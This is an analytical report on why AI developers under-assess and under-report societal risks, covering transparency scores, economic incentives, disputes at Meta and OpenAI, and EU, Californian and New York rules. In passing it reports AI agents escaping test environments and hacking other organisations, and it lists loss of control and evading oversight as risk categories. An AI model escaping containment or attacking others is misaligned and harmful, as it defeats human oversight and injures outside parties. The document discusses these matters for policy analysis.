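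The difference between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how much better outsiders' evaluations are. Suppose a developer publishes a thorough test for hate speech and nothing on the other six subjects. It scores 3 once and 0 six times, an average of 0.43. A university team that publishes the same test scores 3, because the study counts an outside source only on the subjects it evaluated. Developers' release documents average 0.56, while the separate evaluations they publish later average about 2 by the study's counts. The 0.77 includes both, but the separate evaluations are rare and often late. OpenAI's results on the fairness of GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did.

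The gaps in the release documents are therefore better evidence than the difference in averages. Outsiders can fill some of them, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But they can't learn from testing how much the developer paid the people who labelled its data, or how much electricity a training run used.

Environmental reporting has also become rarer. The average score for a year's releases fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. Established companies report less than they used to, so newcomers that never reported much could explain only part of the fall. Meta published detailed evaluations of bias with its early Llama models but only vague remarks with the latest one in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined in similar ways. The overall trend for bias is less certain. The average fell from 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2025, but the 11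 models released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 1.1.

Reuel and colleagues scored the amount of detail reported, not the quality of the tests, so a careful description of a poor bias test could earn a 3. They also left out wider effects on people and society, such as changes in employment, so Anthropic's Economic Index adds nothing to the 0.51 average for its nine releases. Low scores therefore show that developers often publish nothing even about matters within their own control, but they don't prove that developers neglect the wider effects.

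### What people who build and test models say

Readers can't tell from a published document whether a company skipped a test or ran it and didn't publish the result. To find out why so much is missing, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people: five from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society group.

One company employee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplays bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. A university researcher said that hate speech gets more attention than bias because companies already treat offensive output as a risk to their reputation, and see less of a link between bias and reputation.

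Other interviewees described practical obstacles. They knew of no meaningful evaluation for most of the seven subjects, and designing one takes a long time. Environmental damage is hard to estimate even from electricity use, partly because some firms that rent out computing power won't tell customers where their data centres are.

The researchers found their ten interviewees through their own contacts and those of earlier interviewees, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is. The scores help somewhat, because they show that companies that reported figures on environmental damage in 2022 later stopped. The difficulty of measuring that damage doesn't explain the change, since it has always been difficult to measure.

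Non-profits' release documents average 0.56 overall, the same as companies', so the absence of a profit motive doesn't by itself produce more testing. One interviewee suggested that non-profits have less money to spend on it. On environmental cost, where a developer can earn points by writing down facts it already has, non-profits average 1.33 and universities 1.50, compared with 0.59 for companies. This is what one would expect if companies were withholding figures they could easily provide, although non-profits and universities released only 20 of the 186 models.

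### Why assessing can be a bad investment

A company can do too little risk assessment even if nobody there wants to hide anything. The economic argument is that most of the harm falls on others, findings also help competitors, delay costs sales, and a written finding can become evidence against the company that paid for it.

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Suppose an assessment costs a developer $5 million and leads to changes that prevent $100 million of harm. If the developer would have borne 2% of that harm, through lost customers and compensation, assessing saves it $2 million and leaves it $3 million worse off. A company that maximises profit therefore won't assess, although doing so would make society as a whole $95 million better off.

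The figures are invented, but with these costs and benefits the conclusion holds whenever the developer bears less than 5% of the harm. Uncertainty about whether an assessment will lead to useful changes raises that threshold. If only one in four did, the harm averted would average $25 million, and the developer would have to bear 20% of it to break even.

Developers bear more of some harms than of others. A developer can lose a customer when its chatbot gives a wrong dose, but a bookkeeper rejected by a hiring tool was never the developer's customer and may not know the model exists. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Harm to society is usually all three. Developers' scores fit this pattern, since they report most about offensive output, which can embarrass them the same day, and least about the labour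 of people customers never see.

The benefit to competitors matters most for research on a whole type of product. If one company paid to find out whether companion chatbots make people lonelier, every other company that sells them could use the answer. Suppose the study cost $5 million and saved each of five developers $2 million. Together they would gain $10 million, twice the cost, but any developer that paid alone would lose money, and each would prefer that another paid. If three of them split the cost, each would pay about $1.7 million and still save more than it spent. The benefit to competitors matters less for tests of one model's particular faults, because the developer can use the results and keep them to itself.

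Delaying a release for testing can cost a developer more than the testing itself. Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that postpones a release for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. If a new model would bring in $5 million a week in sales that otherwise go to competitors, a two-week delay costs $10 million. But a developer can sell a model while studying how people use it, so fear of delay explains limited testing before release better than it explains a lack of research afterwards.

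### The legal cost of knowing

A study also creates documents, and someone who sues the developer can demand to see them. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company knew or should have known about the danger. Pointing to an internal report is much easier than proving what a careful company would have discovered. The report can also increase the penalty, because US courts usually reserve punitive damages for companies that acted maliciously or knowingly ignored a danger.

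Suppose the $5 million assessment has a 10% chance of documenting a serious harm, and the written record would add $50 million to what the company later pays in court. The assessment then adds another $5 million in expected legal costs.

| In millions of dollars | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | +2 | +100 |
| Cost of the assessment | −5 | −5 |
| Sales lost during a two-week delay | −10 | 0 |
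| Expected legal cost of the findings | −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−18** | **+95** |

The zeros are approximate because lawyers' fees and a longer wait for a better model are losses to society as a whole. Lost sales and compensation are not, since the sales go to competitors and the compensation goes to victims.

The legal cost would deter a developer even if a foundation paid for the study and the developer ran it after release, avoiding any delay. The developer would still expect to gain $2 million and lose $5 million, so it would turn down the free assessment. Reuel and colleagues recommend a safe harbour to protect developers that report in good faith, but the protected document may be the best evidence a victim has.

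Assessing risks can also save a company money if an early finding leads to a repair that prevents a large lawsuit. The legal deterrent to assessment is strongest when the harm has already happened, or when the repair would cost more than the company is willing to spend. It weakens if courts treat a failure to test as negligence, because a company can then be liable for not testing. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users.

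The threat of a lawsuit may be weak when the harm is purely societal, because few people can show a loss. The threat is more serious when a product affects society and also injures identifiable people, as critics say social media injures teenagers.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Facebook (now Meta) had studied how Instagram affected teenagers. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published some of the findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to one internal slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that for the other eleven problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

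The survey recorded the girls' own impressions, so it was weak evidence that Instagram had caused harm, but it was much stronger evidence that people inside the company knew of a possible problem. In October 2023 dozens of US states sued Meta over harm to young users, citing its internal research. A company that had not studied the question would not have had such findings to explain.

It is less clear whether the experience led Meta to do less research. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that the company abandoned a project in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says the method was flawed. The leak can't have been the reason, because the project ended before it happened.

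In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a US Senate committee that company lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on youth safety and other social issues in that part of its business since the start of 2022. It is unclear from the number of approved studies which questions the researchers were free to ask, or from the testimony how typical the restrictions were.

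Meta's case also counts against a simple version of the economic argument, because the company studied the harm even though no law required it to. Companies research their users for commercial reasons, and some of that research will reveal harm. The legal risk then affects what they write down, whom they tell and whether they continue the research.

### OpenAI's economists

Research on jobs carries less legal risk, because a clerk who loses her job to software can't normally sue the company that trained the model. But the findings may be politically awkward for a company that wants governments to welcome its products.

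In 2025, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team (excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). One was Tom Cunningham's, in September 2025. His parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeat the allegation, but both draw on WIRED, so they are not independent evidence.

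OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI is not just a research institution but also puts the technology into the world, so it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. That is a sensible view of what a company should do about a finding, but it leaves open what happens when the company has no solution.

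The team's place in the company makes such a conflict likely. When OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in 2024, the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over responsibility for the economists (Fortune, 2024). According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for managing political crises. OpenAI described the team in a job advertisement as the company's hub for "understanding and communicating" the economic implications of AI. One team can do both, but a disappointing result that helps the company understand those implications is inconvenient to communicate.

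Miles Brundage, who led the disbanded team, also left partly because of limits on publishing, which he said had "become too much". He attributed the limits to OpenAI's prominence, saying its publications were reviewed from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. Such caution can keep research from the public even when no one has decided to hide bad news.

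OpenAI has continued to publish on job losses. A month after Cunningham left, OpenAI (2025) stated in a policy paper that "some jobs will disappear". Richmond's study of jobs for the company warned against understating the long-run impact as well as overstating immediate disruption. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, a post by the economists about how they choose their topics, describes AI as transformational. These publications show that there is no complete ban on the subject, but OpenAI could still be selective about what it publishes.

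Selective publication is hard to detect from the published studies alone, even when every study is sound. Suppose a team completes 20 studies, ten reassuring and ten worrying. If the company publishes all ten reassuring studies and three of the others, 77% of the published studies will be reassuring. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering trials before starting them. A developer could similarly list each study when it starts and later record what became of it. If OpenAI had such a list, outsiders could check Cunningham's complaint.

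A later dispute at OpenAI also concerned what employees may tell outsiders, though it was about safety research rather than effects on society. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, draws the narrower conclusion that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They also decide whether to disclose most of what they learn about society.

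### Research that developers publish anyway

Developers publish some research on how AI affects society. Anthropic's search for conversations that might distort users' beliefs and OpenAI's trial with MIT on loneliness both produced some unwelcome results. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such efforts are voluntary.

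This is consistent with the economic argument, which predicts too little assessment rather than none. If the study in the example cost $1 million instead of $5 million, and involved no delay or legal risk, the developer would gain $1 million by doing it. Analysing conversations the company already stores is relatively cheap, and it also shows the company what its customers want. One would therefore expect developers to publish many studies of how people use their products and few that follow people for years, which is roughly what they do.

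Legal risk explains less of the pattern. It is consistent with the large amount of published research on jobs, where lawsuits are unlikely. But developers also published the studies of loneliness and of distorted beliefs, both of which could help someone sue a chatbot company. Employees' values and the hope of a good reputation with customers, recruits and governments may matter too. These companies may also hold less favourable findings that they haven't published.

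### When competition helps

Competition can also help safety, although it is harmful in the argument about delay. Tsoy (2026) shows this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* with a mathematical model of a market in which one AI developer supplies several competing companies. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Only the agencies face fines or lose reputation for such mistakes.

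First, the developer decides how much safety training to give its AI model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the developer's fee, is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b is the extra cost of unsafe behaviour. The amount of training data is k for the agency and n for the developer. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general data suits an agency's needs less well than the agency's own data. The exponent β determines how quickly more data reduces mistakes.

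Tsoy finds that the agencies aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from the others. Winning those customers adds to the agency's profits but not to the industry's total, because they only move from one agency to another. Suppose there are five agencies, β is 1, and their services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical). Each agency then aims for about 1.9 times as much effective safety training as would maximise the industry's profits.

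This effect is limited because competition also reduces profits, which lowers the return on safety training. In some cases, more competition therefore leads to less safety spending overall.

The developer may do too little because it gains from a safer model only through higher fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5. If the agencies also do some training of their own, the developer uses only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but each negotiates separately.

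In that example, the agencies make up the whole difference, so their chatbots are just as safe. But the arrangement is wasteful, because five agencies each pay for work that the developer could have done once. Tsoy also finds that moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer changes only the fees, which matters for remedies based on liability.

Agencies can make up for missing safety training because each sees its own chatbot's mistakes. That would not work for a missing assessment of societal-level risks, which can arise across many organizations. A single employer, for example, cannot see whether others are rejecting the same people.

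Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. It also covers spending on training, not on finding out what harm a product does. Its main measure of welfare counts profits and consumers' gains from their purchases, but doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers. The agencies may therefore overspend by this measure and still spend too little to protect the public.

The helpful effect of competition depends most on b, the cost of unsafe behaviour to the companies that use the model. If b is zero, safety training lowers nobody's costs, and neither the agencies nor the developer will pay for any. For the ten employers that share one hiring model, b is close to zero. Each fills its vacancy, and none loses business to a competitor when the bookkeeper can't find work anywhere.

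## Laws that require AI developers to assess risks to society

A government can require developers to look for harm that affects neither them nor their customers. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring this. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks to, among other things, "the society as a whole", a phrase broad enough to cover every societal harm in the earlier examples. The requirement's practical effect depends heavily on one condition in the Act's definition of systemic risk and on a Code of Practice that developers can choose to sign.

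### Which models and risks the AI Act covers

The duty applies only to models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk. The law firm Steptoe summarises the classification in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take a computer doing a million billion operations a second about 317 years. The European Commission can also designate a model, based partly on how many people and businesses use it.

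*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The duty to assess covers risks from a model's development, release and use, so a developer can't ignore a risk just because it arises in another company's product.

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "high-impact capabilities". It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The effect must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

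The examples in Recital 110 fit badly with the condition about capabilities because they include discriminatory content, which much older models also produce. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but doesn't create duties, so a developer can't simply treat the examples as a list of what to assess. Most of the later disagreement comes from the mismatch between the examples and the condition.

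### How the Code of Practice works

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to assess a systemic risk, which the EU AI Act itself does not do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code that summer, and Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the procedure in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help someone manipulate voters.

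1. The developer identifies the systemic risks that could come from the model. Harmful manipulation is always one of them.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as a foreign government using the model to hold personalised conversations with millions of voters.
3. It analyses the risk. This means gathering evidence from research, past incidents and interviews, testing the model, and tracing how its abilities could lead to the harm.
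4. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
5. It compares the estimate with limits that it chose and justified beforehand, and leaves a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again.
6. It sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion.
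7. It monitors the model after release, and normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

Parts of this procedure address weaknesses in current practice. Developers have to consider whether test results hold outside the test, and monitoring can include a model's effects on people as well as its behaviour. Outside evaluators get free access. The developer also promises not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules such as not misusing confidential data or deliberately disrupting the service. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms give outside researchers a safe harbour, but they don't protect a developer from the consequences of its own findings.

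The procedure is looser about estimates and limits. A developer can express an estimate as a probability distribution or as a single word such as "moderate". The developer also chooses how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question that choice, but the Code sets no common limit that would let the Office compare one company's "moderate" with another's.

### Four fixed risks and an open list

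Samwald and colleagues require every signatory to assess the four risks that the Systemic Risk Index covers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of the four to the societal harms discussed so far, but it is defined narrowly, as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or important decision-makers. A covert campaign to swing a referendum clearly fits this definition, but a chatbot that leans slightly towards one party when voters ask it for honest advice might not, even if it has the same effect on the vote, because nobody planned the distortion.

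The developer must identify other systemic risks through an open process. It must list risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples including public mental health, democratic processes, economic security, discrimination, the environment and concentration of power. It then considers the nature and causes of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

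| | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to consider it? | Yes | Yes, if it could come from the model and be systemic |
| Does the developer have to analyse it in full? | Yes | Only if the developer identifies it as systemic |
| How does the developer set its limits? | Measurable tiers, based on what the model can do | The same tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |

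Once a developer has identified a risk of either kind, it has to follow the same steps. For a threat to public mental health, it has to write scenarios, estimate the harm and justify releasing the model, just as it would for a biological weapon. The decision about which risks are systemic therefore matters more than the later steps.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

The open process could apply, for example, to mass emotional dependence, in which millions of people come to rely on a chatbot for comfort and withdraw from one another. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI linked heavy use of ChatGPT with dependence but couldn't show that one caused the other. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If the same share applied to a model with 100 million users in the EU, about 150,000 people a week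 would show such signs.

A developer acting in good faith would put this risk on its list, because public mental health is one of the Code's examples. Two of the three conditions also look easy to meet, since the model reaches a very large number of people and the effect could spread through companion apps that other companies build on it.

As with the companion app that keeps people at home, the risk of emotional dependence might not meet the condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. If "specific" means that weaker models can't cause the harm, emotional dependence isn't a systemic risk, and the developer doesn't have to analyse it, however many people it affects.

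Part of the Code's text supports this strict reading. The Code separately lists "capability-dependent" as a characteristic that contributes to a systemic risk but isn't essential, meaning that the risk grows with a model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier of those capabilities. That entry would be almost redundant if a risk counted as "specific" to advanced capabilities whenever better models made it worse.

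But a strict reading would exclude manipulation and cyber offence, two of the four specified risks, because older models can also write misleading political messages and help with simple cyberattacks. Their place on the list makes more sense if "specific" means that advanced capabilities make a harm substantially more likely or more severe. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to resolve doubts in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is. On this broader reading, emotional dependence could qualify if better memory, a more natural voice or a more convincing show of sympathy increased it.

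A developer could test that claim by randomly giving some users the new model and others an older one. Suppose 2.0% of people become dependent on the older model within a few months and 2.4% on the new one. A trial with about 21,000 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is large for a university but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A developer that skips the trial can say it has no evidence that the risk is specific to its new model, but that is a poor reason to stop assessing the risk. The Code's preamble recognises the importance of precaution where the data don't yet permit a complete assessment.

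Even if the risk meets the condition, the result could depend on the limit the developer chooses. Suppose the developer treats signs of strong attachment in 0.15% of users as its estimate of harm. That estimate would be below a limit of 0.2% but above a limit of 0.1%, and neither limit has any scientific basis yet. The percentage would also leave out the friends whom users no longer call, and it might include people who were isolated before they used the app. The AI Office could ask for better evidence, but it would first have to notice the problem in a report that may be hundreds of pages long.

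Outsiders will usually find it hard to learn what a developer decided. Developers have to describe in the Model Report how they identified risks, but the Code doesn't explicitly require them to give a reason for each risk they rejected. The full report goes to the AI Office, which has to keep trade secrets confidential. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore can't count from public documents how many developers have treated a fifth risk as systemic.

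Some developers publish tests on other subjects. In November 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests in its system cards, starting with the GPT-5.1 models. These tests check whether a model's replies encourage unhealthy attachment. They are useful evidence about the product, but they don't estimate how many people become dependent or what happens to them. A company can also run such tests without classifying the risk as systemic.

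### The dispute over the third draft

Earlier drafts treated these other risks differently. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) required developers to assess a short list of "selected" risks and moved most others to an appendix of risks developers could consider. As Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* points out, the optional list included risks to free expression, privacy, non-discrimination and critical infrastructure. Developers had to set risk tiers only for the selected risks.

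That month, several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including members of the European Parliament from different parties, objected in a letter to the Commission that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to democracy and fundamental rights voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the law covers with which risks developers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the law covers it, but the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks that come from wide use rather than from a new ability.

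The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, and its reading fits Recital 110. It fits Article 3(65) less well, because there the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describe the risk, not the model. The drafters didn't invent that condition. A court would have to weigh the wording against the law's purpose, and none has yet done so.

The digital rights organisation CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that developers would have little reason to look for risks on the optional list. It said independent evaluators wouldn't make up for this, because they only had to examine risks the developer had selected. CDT also disputed the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but could be more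 prejudiced against its speakers.

The drafters had serious reasons for a short list. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups, describes three of them to argue against them. Many companies already had safety frameworks for a few severe risks, so a similar list would make compliance easier. Risks to rights often depend on the finished product, so the company that builds it may be better placed to assess them. The Act also ties its definition of systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

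Another good argument for the short list is that a developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, but has no comparable test for damage to democracy. One of the draft's stated principles was that measures should be specific enough for developers to know how to meet them. If the law demanded an assessment of everything, developers might produce long documents with little evidence in them, and the AI Office would have to read them all. Indifference to social effects is unlikely to explain the short list, since one of the draft's vice-chairs, Reuel, led the study of how little developers report about them.

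Some critics wanted a longer list, but Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, objected in its *EU AI Act* comments that the selected risks could shut out smaller developers and researchers. It preferred a code that let companies concentrate on more immediate problems. A start-up that can check its model for bias may not be able to afford a study of whether the model could escape human control.

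The argument from testing is a reason to use different methods for different risks, but not to leave a risk out. A developer can still review studies, interview the people affected and monitor use, all methods the Code accepts. The argument that product builders are better placed holds for one employer's misuse of a hiring tool, but not for the combined effect of ten employers using the same model. CDT adds that a company building on a model gets little information about how the developer trained it, and may be unable to fix its faults.

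The final text is a compromise between the critics and developers. It drops the optional appendix and requires signatories to search for risks of all five types and report how they did so. Its examples now include the environment, which CDT had found missing from the draft. But only the four specified risks are certain to receive a full assessment. The Code still counts any other risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so developers can set aside risks that they judge don't meet this condition.

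In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human rights organisation that had joined the protests, called the final code more balanced than the earlier drafts. It welcomed the inclusion of democratic integrity and human rights, but still thought the Commission had put companies' interests ahead of requests for stronger protection.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, examine a model and have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

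A fine of that size could change the calculation in which a developer lost $18 million by assessing a risk. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. Assessing the risk is then cheaper if skipping the assessment would raise the chance of that fine by more than 3 percentage points. The law may also lower this threshold because it binds competitors. If every developer has to delay a release for testing, none loses sales to a rival that tests less. Without the $10 million in lost sales, assessing the risk costs the developer $8 million, and the threshold falls to about 1.3 percentage points.

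The calculation works well for the four specified risks, where a missing assessment is plainly a breach, but less well for emotional dependence. A developer that never studied emotional dependence can argue that the risk wasn't "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and a regulator may hesitate to impose a large fine when the meaning of that word is disputed. A fine also can't ensure that an assessment is good, because the cheapest way to avoid the fine may be to write a polished report about a weak study.

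The first known use of the new powers concerns security. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews described this as the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

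It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, 2026), and Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies here. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This question matters less for societal effects such as dependence or job losses, which mostly arise after release, when the exemption no longer applies.

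None of the reported questions to the two companies concerns public opinion, mental health or work. Four months of enforcement is too short to conclude that the AI Office will neglect these subjects. The hacks were an easier place to start because they had victims, dates and a confession.

The Code's rules on serious incidents also favour such cases. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. The report must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation, and name the victim or affected group. A slow fall in trust or a gradual rise in loneliness would be very hard to report this way. The AI Office would have to find such changes in developers' regular reports or in research by others.

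### California and New York

American states have written narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of the assessment. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

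California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

Emotional dependence doesn't meet this definition because it isn't a single incident, can't be dated, and involves none of the listed kinds of conduct. A covert campaign that changed the winner of an election would probably fall outside the definition too, unless it also caused deaths or enormous damage to property. But the narrow definition makes the duty clearer, since a developer can't easily dispute whether help with a biological weapon is on the list. The public also gets to read a summary of the assessment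 without first having to show that publication would reduce the risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California gives them 15 days if there is no imminent danger to life. Neither state requires developers to search for harm to elections, public information or access to work.

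### Impact assessments by the organisations that use AI

Article 27 of the AI Act also creates a duty that comes closer to the hiring and lending examples. Certain deployers of high-risk AI systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use one. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect and how it could harm them, how humans will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national regulator of the results.

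The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. CDT notes that this leaves out most private organisations. For example, a private company that screens job applicants with AI doesn't normally have to assess the AI's effect on their rights in this way, although the Act classifies hiring as a high-risk use.

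Even the banks' assessments could miss the creditworthy applicants whom every bank rejects, because each bank would examine only its own system. If each bank named the underlying model and shared suitably protected data about its decisions, the regulator could look for these applicants by comparing decisions across banks, which no single bank can do. This would cost far less than a new study by every bank.

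None of these assessments is compulsory yet. They were due to become so in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons include delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs a lending model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without an assessment.

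The same regulation makes separate arrangements for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The assessment of this AI starts with the risk reports that the companies running these services already have to produce under the EU's Digital Services Act.

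## What a similar duty has produced on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to assess their effects on society every year since 2023. The results are the best available evidence of what companies write when such assessments are legally required, and of how regulators respond to poor ones.

### What the law demands

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of the DSA lists four groups of systemic risk. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) summarises them as illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; risks to civic discourse, elections and public security; and risks to public health and minors, including mental wellbeing. Unlike the AI Act, the DSA doesn't limit systemic risks to those specific to advanced capabilities, so a platform has to consider damage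 to elections however old its technology is.

Companies also have to assess risks before they launch important new features. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against each risk. Each year, the company pays an independent auditor to check whether it has complied. The company has to publish the assessment and the audit, though it may remove confidential information. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the usual maximum for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

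The first reports became public in late November 2024, more than a year after companies wrote the earliest assessments. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) describes immediate questions about their timing, redactions and inconsistent formats.

### What the published assessments contain

The reports are substantial. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* credits Meta with a lot of work by many internal teams on 122 separate risks. For each problem area, Meta describes its rules, the trends it expects, and its safeguards and their limits.

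Most companies rate the severity and probability of a risk before any safeguards (the inherent risk) and again with the safeguards in place (the residual risk). But they use different scales, so one company's "medium" can't be compared with another's. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) found that Snapchat has three levels for both severity and probability, TikTok, X and LinkedIn have five for severity and four for probability, and Google has no scale.

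Meta sorts risks into tiers, where a higher number means a greater risk. Its 2024 reports contain these ratings:

| Type of illegal content | Facebook, before safeguards | Facebook, after | Instagram, before safeguards | Instagram, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
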